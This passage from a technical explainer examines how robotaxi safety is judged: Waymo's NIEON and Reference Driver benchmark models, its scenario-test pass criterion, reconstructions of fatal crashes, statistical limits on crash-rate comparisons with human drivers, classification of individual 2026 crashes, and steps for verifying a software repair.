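| Sober, attentive driver | No more collisions than a model of such a driver has in the same scenarios | Someone has to decide how quickly the model reacts |
| No unreasonable risk | No kind of situation in which the danger is unacceptable | People disagree about what is unreasonable |
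| Maximum rate of harm | Less than one fatal crash per 200 million miles | Too rare to measure before launch |

The choice between the first two makes a large difference. Without the 30 percent of deaths in crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit, the US rate for 2024 would fall from 1.19 to about 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet with one death per 100 million miles would be safer than the average driver but about 20 percent more dangerous than drivers under the limit. The 0.83 figure is only a rough guide, because alcohol did not cause all of the excluded crashes and drivers under the limit can still be tired or distracted.

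A maximum rate avoids the comparison with people, but checking it takes a lot of driving. Even with no fatal crashes, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it has fewer than one fatal crash per 200 million miles. An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. A fleet that halves road deaths might still be unacceptably dangerous around school buses, so some testers also require that no single kind of situation carry an unreasonable risk.

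### Competent drivers in standards and law

ISO 34502, a voluntary international standard for scenario-based testing published in 2022, allows two kinds of test objective. As Kusano and colleagues explain, a developer can set an upper limit on how often the system behaves dangerously, or require the system to prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent.

UN Regulation 157, which is already in force for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, also uses a competent driver as its benchmark. Its driver models cannot steer, and they respond after a fixed time, although people respond faster in some situations than in others. A UN working group approved a draft of broader rules for automated driving systems in January 2026, and the UN forum for vehicle regulations was due to vote on it in June.

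The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't set response times or collision rates, so the practical standard depends on the principles and the tests based on them. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

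### How NIEON responds

The attentive-driver model that Waymo used with its 13,000 scenarios is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". No human drives like this all the time, since even careful people glance at the dashboard. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) describe how the model works in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*.

Suppose an oncoming car drifts over the centre line. An attentive driver starts by assuming that the car will stay in its lane. At a time T₁, the car first moves in a way that conflicts with this assumption. At a later time T₂, it is clear that the car is entering the driver's lane. The model calculates the response time from the interval between the two:

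t = a + b·(T₂ − T₁),

where t counts from T₁, and Waymo estimates a and b from recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for a and 0.8 for b, a car that bursts out of a side street and becomes an obvious threat within 0.25 seconds gets a response after 0.7 seconds. If a car drifts across so slowly that the threat takes 1.5 seconds to become obvious, the response comes after 1.7 seconds.

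The simulation then tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. It excludes any swerve that leaves the road or hits a kerb. Braking builds up to 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds, and sideways acceleration can reach 6.4 m/s². Waymo uses whichever manoeuvre has the best outcome as the reference. This makes NIEON harder to match than a real driver with the same response time, because a real driver has to choose a direction before knowing whether the other driver will wake up and steer back.

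The response time is more open to dispute. People at Waymo mark T₁ and T₂ by hand, following written guidelines. If they place both moments 0.2 seconds too late, the model responds 0.2 seconds too late, and a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres in that time. This would make the test easier for Waymo's software to pass. An outside reviewer could check for this error by having several people mark the same scenes without knowing how the software performed.

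### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced a newer model called the Reference Driver, or ReD. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would respond, while ReD also simulates how the person chooses a manoeuvre and changes it as the situation develops. ReD doesn't require anyone to mark times by hand, so Waymo could run it automatically on thousands of scenarios.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people and animals act to keep their experiences close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions. The model turns this into three steps, which it repeats many times during a conflict.

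1. Update beliefs. The simulated driver judges an approaching car by its apparent size and how fast that size is growing, and can't perceive very slow growth. From this, the model generates many possible paths for the car. It favours paths that follow the rules of the road until the car starts to break them.
2. Accumulate surprise. The model scores how badly the driver's current plan is likely to turn out and adds this to a running total. The driver keeps to the plan until the total reaches a threshold.
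3. Choose a manoeuvre. The model then compares a limited number of new plans that combine braking, steering and accelerating. It picks the one with the best balance between avoiding a collision, leaving a safe margin, keeping speed, staying in lane and avoiding harsh control movements.

In one simulation, the driver followed a car that suddenly braked. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to make a new plan. Moving a foot to the brake pedal took 0.2 seconds more, so the driver's car began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

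Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations. They tuned it by hand to fit the first two and then ran it in the third without further changes.

| Situation | Human data | How well the model fitted |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Earlier experiments and recordings of real driving | Response times followed the human trend, and the model braked harder in more urgent cases, as people do |
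| An oncoming car enters the lane | British simulator study with 21 or 22 people per version | Typical response times and escape directions were similar, but when the car came only partly into the lane, the model steered at least half a second later than people |
| A car turns right into the driver's path | Canadian simulator study with 26 people per version | Typical response times were generally within 0.2 seconds, with somewhat fewer collisions than people had when the car turned without stopping |

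The third result is the strongest because the researchers had not fitted the model to those data. But all three situations involved only one other vehicle, which did not react to the driver. The model's response times also varied less than people's, probably because every run used the same simulated driver.

The second situation is close to a drowsy driver crossing the centre line. In one version, the oncoming car approached at a shallow angle, heading straight for the driver. Most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82 percent of runs. Schumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the driver being unsure whether the other car will continue or turn back, and so waiting too long for a clear way out. When they let the model compare ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52 percent of runs.

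A realistic human model can therefore be a lenient standard. If a robotaxi only had to do no worse than this model, it could hit four out of five such drivers and still pass. NIEON may be less realistic in these cases, but it could set a higher standard because it gets the best of three manoeuvres. Waymo describes ReD as a careful and competent driver, but doesn't say in its announcement whether ReD uses the same settings as the research model or how often it crashes in this situation.

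Waymo has released the research code under a licence for non-commercial use. Academics can use it to test the model's assumptions, but another company would need different terms to use it in commercial development.

### Waymo's pass criterion

In the test that Kusano and colleagues describe, Waymo's software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference model, NIEON, in each of 35 groups of scenarios. It also had to meet this standard across all vehicle scenarios combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Requiring it to match NIEON in every scenario would be unreasonable, because NIEON's result in each one is the best of three manoeuvres, selected afterwards.

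The groups prevent strong results in one kind of conflict from hiding weak results in another. Suppose the software has 5 collisions with cars that run red lights, compared with the model's 15, and 12 collisions with pedestrians, compared with the model's 8. The software has fewer collisions in total, 17 against 23, but it fails because it collides with more pedestrians than the model does.

A collision counts as a serious-injury event when the estimated chance of a serious injury reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5 percent for collisions between vehicles, 1.5 percent for child pedestrians, and 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Thresholds are simple to apply but lose information. If ten collisions between vehicles each had a 4.9 percent chance of a serious injury, none would count, although the chance of at least one serious injury among them would be about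 40 percent.

Waymo can make the test stricter by reducing the value of *a* in the response-time formula, which has an effect similar to comparing the software with human drivers who respond faster. It uses a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, and says that it tightens both over time. Kusano and colleagues don't give the values, so an outsider who learns that the software passed can't tell how quickly it had to respond.

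### The reconstructed fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues tested Waymo's software against NIEON in simulations of real fatal crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded cases with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or unsuitable roads, leaving 39 in which Waymo's system could replace the driver who had to respond.

In three of these, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and no action by the Waymo would have helped. In another 20, the Waymo avoided the conflict without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by keeping to the speed limit or slowing early. In the remaining 16 conflicts, it had to brake hard or swerve.

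| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Prevented in intersection conflicts | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Prevented in pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk compared with the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

The difference in collisions comes from only two conflicts. If the software and NIEON were equally good, and each conflict was equally likely to favour either, Waymo would do better in both one time in four. The injury results are somewhat stronger, because the software had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six conflicts in which NIEON crashed, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across another's path, so they provide little evidence about other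 kinds of conflict. The software and NIEON both avoided every head-on collision, so the study can't show which handles a drowsy driver drifting across the centre line better.

All four authors worked for Waymo, and the company built the simulator, the software and the reference model. Some of their choices reduce the risk of bias. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing the purpose, and the simulation assumed that Waymo's software ran slower than it usually does. Still, nobody outside the company can rerun the comparison. SAE International published the study in April 2026, but the text and the software date from 2022, so the results don't describe the current system.

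The comparison also covers only the responder role. In 52 other simulations, Waymo's system replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and no collision occurred. This mostly shows that the software doesn't repeat human mistakes such as running a red light. The simulations don't test for mistakes that the software might make and people wouldn't, such as stopping in a freeway lane because of a routing error.

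### Reacting well and approaching carefully

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also claimed, based on its model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

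If Waymo's claim is right, the car reacted well. If both drivers brake at 8.3 m/s², hitting the child at 6 mph instead of 14 requires responding about a quarter of a second sooner. An impact at 6 mph is far less likely to cause a serious injury.

NHTSA opened an investigation with a different question. It wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children around. Approach speed matters a great deal here. With the same braking from the same place, the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in time is

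√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph.

The Waymo would have avoided the collision at a speed about 1 mph lower, if the child had appeared at the same distance and Waymo's rounded figures are accurate. A person who had slowed to 10 mph beside the double-parked cars would also have stopped in time, even if they had reacted as late as the driver in Waymo's model. This doesn't prove that 17 mph was careless, because many collisions would have been avoided at a slightly lower speed. But a careful driver might well have slowed down there before seeing the child.

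A comparison with NIEON can't show whether Waymo's software chose a safe speed and position, because the model takes over at that same speed and position. If the software approaches a school too fast, the modeled driver also starts out too fast. Kusano and colleagues report a related effect in their scenario test. A new version of the software braked for pedestrians where the old version had passed close by them, which led to more simulated collisions. The new version still met the criterion, partly because its behavior also changed when the reference model began to act.

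In the Chandler crashes, careful driving before the conflict prevented 20 of the 36 avoidable collisions, while urgent braking and swerving prevented 12. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that testing this careful driving would require another reference model. Waymo says ReD can simulate how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. But all three situations in the validation study tested responses to a conflict, not whether the model slows down beside parked cars near a school. A tester could record how fast careful drivers approach such places and compare their speeds with those of the model and the robotaxi before any child appears.

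### Cases that people find easy

Koopman objects that even if an automated vehicle outperforms people in difficult conflicts, it must also match them in cases they find easy. A robotaxi that avoids a speeding red-light runner but drives into a clearly visible pedestrian would not seem competent to most people, even if it had few collisions overall.

Waymo's scenario test is a poor way to find such failures. Kusano and colleagues concentrate on scenarios that NIEON passes at one response time and fails at another, because these best distinguish good performance from bad. They argue that adding more easy scenarios wouldn't change the result, because the software and the model would both avoid the collision. This assumes that situations that are easy for a person are also easy for the software. Waymo uses other tests to look for unexpected failures, so this gap in the pass mark isn't necessarily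 a gap in its whole programme.

Liu and colleagues designed their test partly for this reason. They cite research in which over 90 percent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test therefore needs to include ordinary situations. The figure doesn't make them riskier than unusual ones, because cars spend nearly all their time in ordinary situations.

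Fortune (2024) reported that Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's vehicle testing centre, has called for a national driving test that automated vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. His group's version resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as following another car, turning left and responding to an oncoming car that enters the lane. The cases range from easy to very difficult. The vehicle attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once. It must pass all 14 skills to pass the test.

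Liu and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the open-source system Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills in simulation. The table shows 8 of the 14 skills.

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming car enters the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Another car turns left across the path | 99 | 56% | Fail |
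| Turning right | 37 | 32% | Fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% | Fail |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |

The pedestrian results support Koopman's objection. Autoware never hit anyone at a crosswalk but usually hit people who crossed elsewhere. The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had the same weakness. In one failed case from Liu and colleagues' earlier version of the study, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, and the researchers rated the risk as low. Autoware did not brake until the car was very close, and then braked at no more than 2.5 m/s², less than a third of the deceleration available to NIEON.

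The earlier version, from May 2025, also reported six passes in its results table, but not for the same six skills. Autoware failed on cars cutting in and passed on left turns across traffic, and both results were reversed in the later version. The researchers had changed the number of cases for both skills, which may explain part of the difference. An official test would need fixed rules for choosing cases, so that a change in the result reflects a change in the vehicle. Feng Guo, a data scientist quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026), also sees the choice of scenarios as a central problem.

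Failing a vehicle after one collision is strict but still leaves uncertainty about its true collision rate. With 51 cases and three attempts at each, a system that crashes in 1 percent of attempts has about a 22 percent chance of passing. A system that completes all 153 attempts without a collision could still have a true collision rate of about 2 percent in such cases.

Liu and colleagues also ran the test on a real track with a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, with a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with the dummy car turning left across its path and five with the dummy child crossing outside a crosswalk. They describe the trial as a demonstration, and ten successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 26 percent. They have not published a test of Waymo's software, so their results can't be used to check the company's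 comparison with NIEON.

The 2026 version also grades how cautiously the vehicle drives. Autoware passed the cut-in cases without a collision but overreacted in 81 percent of them. It also often waited several seconds before driving on after pedestrians had left a crosswalk. This driving would get full marks in a test that counted only collisions, but a car that brakes too hard when another vehicle cuts in may be hit from behind.

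## Reading the crash record

Waymo has now driven far enough without a human at the wheel for analysts to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. But severe crashes are so rare that only a handful occur in hundreds of millions of miles, and the comparison depends heavily on which crashes and which human drivers analysts count.

### How many miles are enough

A fleet that has driven n miles without a fatal crash could still have a fatal crash rate above zero. If its true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about

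e^(−r·n),

which falls to 5 percent when r·n is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: zero events in n miles puts the rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The rule also gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is safer than a given rate.

| US deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Period | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Rate used by RAND in 2016 | 275 million |
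| 1.19 | 2024 | 252 million |
| 1.10 | 2025, early estimate | 273 million |
| 0.99 | First quarter of 2026, early estimate | 303 million |

The last two rates come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) and *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). The 275 million miles is a well-known result from *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the result. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances, so test driving alone couldn't prove a vehicle safe before its release.

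Waymo reported in 2026 that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, a rate that covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Its safety data page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so the total was probably about 320 million by the end of September and should reach about 370 million by the end of the year. Kalra and Paddock were still right about testing before release, because Waymo drove nearly all of these miles after opening its service to the public.

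The zero-event rule no longer applies to Waymo, because at least one person has died in a crash involving its cars. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and its driver fled, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. With one event, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and a fleet would need about 430 million miles to show that its rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles. With two events, the 3 becomes 6.3, and the fleet would need about 570 million miles.

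That comparison also mixes two units. The national rate counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a better benchmark. In the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, the researchers counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles.

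One fatal crash in 271.3 million miles would put Waymo's rate below about 1.7 per 100 million miles with 95 percent confidence, and two would put it below about 2.3. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024, and the Tucson.com figures start in June 2025. Neither covers the months between, so one additional fatal crash in that period would raise the limit from 1.7 to 2.3. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

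### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injury crashes are common enough to give clearer results. Waymo reports 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, an 82 percent reduction. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports a 95 percent reduction. The published figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because there were only about three, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

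The reductions vary widely by type of crash. Every row of the table covers crashes with an injury, except the last, which covers crashes in which an airbag inflated.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
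| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Head-on (airbag crashes) | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |

In most two-car crashes, one driver makes the first mistake and the other has to respond. If a robotaxi never made the first mistake but responded no better than a human, it would have about half the expected number of crashes. At intersections, half would be about 200 crashes, and Waymo had 15. Its cars therefore seem to avoid many crashes that other drivers would otherwise cause, for example by running red lights.

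The head-on figures are less encouraging. Half of 13 is six or seven, and Waymo had nine. The difference could easily be due to chance, but these figures provide no evidence that Waymo's cars avoid a drowsy driver drifting over the centre line more often than people do.

Waymo excludes freeways from both its own figures and the human ones. Within each city, it gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82.

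Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at those hours than people do, the comparison understates Waymo's safety relative to human drivers.

### The independent comparison

Teoh and colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently, by reading the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Many of the reports describe trivial contacts. In Waymo's figures, 41 percent of its reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph. The researchers kept only 22 percent of the 736 crashes in their final sample, which covered all operators.

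For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, a reduction of 68 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40. The width of such an interval depends almost entirely on the smaller count. With k crashes, the limits are roughly

ratio × exp(±1.96/√k).

With 64 crashes, the interval runs from about 22 percent below the ratio to 28 percent above it. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, for which the ratio was 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's rate could be well below the human rate or several times higher. The 900,509 human crashes in the study add almost nothing to the uncertainty.

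Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40 percent less often than they ran into the back of human-driven vehicles, but this second difference could be due to chance, because the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03 and so includes 1, which would mean no difference.

The two studies differ widely on Austin and San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, while Teoh and colleagues found 3 percent more crashes of all kinds per mile, based on only two Waymo crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds, based on 25 Waymo crashes. Part of the San Francisco gap arises because the studies count different kinds of crash, but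 more of it comes from their different human baselines. If we apply Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the IIHS's human injury rates, we get 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. In San Francisco we get 1.87, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

The likely reason is that the IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, since those streets are more dangerous for everyone. But with a human rate of 1.87, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64 percent instead of 90.

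Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). When the car is empty, a crash that would have hurt a passenger hurts nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment have also fallen by 82 percent. This is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain most of the reduction in injuries, though they probably explain some of it.

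### What is known about other operators

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. The IIHS sample includes 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police and ten Zoox crashes. Ten crashes would be a terrible record over one million miles but an excellent one over 100 million, and nobody outside Zoox can tell which figure is closer to its actual mileage. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and Understanding AI's review in 2026, but it redacts almost all the important details.

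Cruise published a comparison of its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the underlying study for not explaining clearly how it identified crashes inside the city. Cruise stopped driverless service in 2023, so its figures are of little use for judging the companies operating now.

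*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. Among crashes of driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23 to 46 percent of the human share, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19 to 56 percent of the human share. This method can't show whether an operator crashes more or less often than people do. The results also provide little information about companies other than Waymo, which accounted for 79 percent of the driverless crashes. Cruise appears to account for most of the rest.

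### Should the baseline include drunk drivers?

The human rates above include crashes by drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, acknowledges that this explains part of Waymo's advantage. He says in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the cars don't get drunk or distracted and, as far as he knows, don't speed.

Including these drivers is right if the question is how robotaxis change road safety, because some people now drive drunk, and each trip a robotaxi takes over from one of them is a benefit. But knowing that a robotaxi is safer than a drunk driver doesn't help a passenger choose between a robotaxi and a taxi with a sober driver. For legal liability, Koopman and a colleague similarly propose comparing an automated vehicle with an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver".

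Excluding impaired drivers can substantially lower the human crash rate. In a hypothetical city, human drivers cover 1,000 million miles and are in 4,000 injury crashes. Impaired drivers account for 2 percent of the miles and 1,000 of the crashes. The rate per million miles is 4.0 for all drivers and about 3.1 (3,000/980) for unimpaired drivers.

| Robotaxi fleet | Injury crashes per million miles | Compared with all drivers | Compared with unimpaired drivers |
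|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 80% fewer | 74% fewer |
| B | 3.2 | 20% fewer | 5% more |

The choice of baseline hardly affects the conclusion about fleet A but reverses it for fleet B. Waymo's injury record is closer to fleet A's. Even if unimpaired drivers crashed only half as often as the average driver, Waymo's 82 percent reduction would be 64 percent when measured against them. The baseline would matter more for deaths, because alcohol is involved in a larger share of fatal crashes, and for a new operator whose record was only slightly better than average.

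Nobody can calculate the real crash rate of sober drivers in these cities, because nobody records how many miles drunk people drive. Removing every crash that involves alcohol isn't a good substitute, because it also removes crashes in which a drunk driver hit a sober one. Those crashes belong in a sober driver's record, since drunk drivers hit robotaxis too.

The answer for society also assumes that robotaxis replace an average mix of driving. The average overstates the benefit if most riders would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver, and understates it if many would have driven home from a bar after drinking.

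Some critics object to the cars in the baseline as well as the drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they argue that comparing new vehicles full of sensors with an ageing fleet of human-driven cars mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles suggest that newer cars explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. The insurer Swiss Re led the claims study with Waymo, and the study doesn't separate sober drivers from drunk ones either.

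### The 78 serious crashes

Rates can't show what happened in any one crash, so Understanding AI's reviewer read Waymo's reports on 78 driverless crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
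| No contact with the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 13 it was moving, and in six it was yielding. The unclear cases include one in Phoenix, where a Waymo braked for a dog and the vehicle behind hit it.

Understanding AI concludes that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of the 78 crashes, but the categories support only the narrower claim that another road user usually made the obvious mistake. "Not at fault" means the driver broke no legal duty, while "unavoidable" means no reasonable action would have prevented the crash. A driver who hits a stopped car from behind is usually at fault, but the crash was avoidable if the car in front had no good reason to stop there. One Waymo was hit in a no-stopping zone. Another stopped because it had detected a possible emergency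 vehicle that may not have existed.

In the IIHS data, the automated vehicle was the one behind in about 6 percent of rear-end crashes serious enough to report to the police, but the researchers judged it the likely main contributor in 13 percent.

Both reviews depend heavily on the companies' own accounts. Jang measured how much the wording matters using 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. A language model that read the companies' descriptions of these crashes identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only seven, although its instructions were to use the points of contact alone. A human reader may be more careful but has to work from the same text. The Waymo reports could be accurate and still omit details a reviewer needs, such as how abruptly the car braked.

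### Classifying two crashes from 2026

The crashes in Tempe in January and Los Angeles in July show how much judgement goes into a single entry.

| | Tempe, 18 January | Los Angeles, 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| First event | A car ran a red light and hit a car that had a green light | A car hit a pedestrian |
| Contact with a Waymo | Both cars hit the driver's side of two Waymos | The car crossed the centre line and hit the front left of one Waymo |
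| Possible crash type | Secondary | Head-on or secondary |
| Waymos involved | 2 | 1 |
| Worst reported injury | Life-threatening, to the driver with the green light | Serious or critical, to the pedestrian |
| Was the driver who started it impaired? | Suspected, charges pending | Unknown |

FOX 10 reports that one of the pending charges in Tempe is for driving under the age of 21 with alcohol in the body. That charge doesn't establish that the driver's blood alcohol had reached 0.08 g/dL, the threshold used in NHTSA's figures. A careful analyst would enter "suspected" and update the entry when a test result or verdict is available.

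In the Los Angeles crash, the car's path and the time, before six in the morning, are consistent with a drunk or sleeping driver. The path is also consistent with a driver who swerved in panic after hitting the pedestrian or had a medical emergency. Neither ABC7 nor The Machine Record reports any evidence of impairment, so the right entry for impairment is "unknown". Coding such cases as impaired because they look that way would inflate the number of drunk drivers in the data.

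Counting rules also affect the crash rate. Waymo counts vehicles rather than collisions, so the single collision in Tempe can add two to its total. It also classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so the Los Angeles crash would count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo even if its car never touched the pedestrian. The record through June has only about three serious crashes, so one or two such entries can change the rate noticeably.

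Nothing in the reports suggests that a Waymo was at fault in either crash, but it is unclear from them whether a Waymo could have avoided either impact. To judge that for the Los Angeles crash, an investigator would need to know how far away the other car was when it crossed the line, when the Waymo began to brake or steer, and whether the Waymo had free space on its right.

### What crash statistics leave out

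When a robotaxi stops in time for a drunk driver running a red light, its record gains a few miles and no crash. Enough avoided crashes will lower the crash rate, but the rate doesn't show how many there were or how many involved drunk drivers. The published crashes with impaired drivers are therefore mostly those the car failed to avoid. They show how the car fails, but can't be used to calculate how often it succeeds.

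In 2020, Schwall and colleagues reported 18 real contacts involving Waymo's cars, along with 29 from supervised driving that would probably have happened if a test driver had not taken over. A crash record would leave out those 29. Driverless cars have no test driver whose takeovers would flag near misses, so a company would have to find them in its sensor data and choose to publish them.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes crashes in which the robotaxi wasn't touched. After the misrouted Waymo stopped on US 101 in October 2025, four vehicles passed it safely. Then an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but the comparison leaves it out. Police data don't count untouched vehicles either, so the exclusion treats robotaxis and human drivers equally, but it removes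 one of the clearest recent examples of a robotaxi's mistake contributing to a crash.

According to Infobae, Koopman makes the related criticism that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The figures also omit illegal manoeuvres that don't cause a collision. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, its crash rate falls slightly because it has driven farther without a crash.

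## Checking whether a repair worked

To check whether a repair has stopped its robotaxis from passing stopped school buses, a developer has to count how often the fault occurs and how often it could have occurred, because a falling crash rate can't show whether the repair worked. Waymo has made repairs to how its robotaxis handle school buses, roadworks and floods, and similar incidents occurred after all three.

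### From one failure to a repair

Suppose a robotaxi brakes too late for a drunk driver who runs a red light. A thorough repair has seven steps.

1. Contain the problem. The developer keeps its cars away from the conditions that caused trouble, for example by avoiding that road when the bars close.
2. Find the cause. The sensors may have detected the other car late, the software may have predicted that it would stop, or the planner may have waited too long to brake.
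3. Generalise from the incident. Engineers vary the speed, direction and lighting in simulation to find other situations that trigger the same fault.
4. Change the software. They retrain a network on more examples or add a rule.
5. Test for side effects. They run the old and new software on the whole scenario set and examine every case in which the new version does worse. A car that now brakes hard for all fast cross traffic would avoid the drunk driver, but other drivers might hit it from behind.
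6. Release the change gradually, so that a mistake affects only a few cars at first.
7. Measure again on the road, counting both failures and successes.

As with Uber's revised software, replaying the original incident is not enough, because the engineers designed the repair with that incident in mind.

### The school-bus violations

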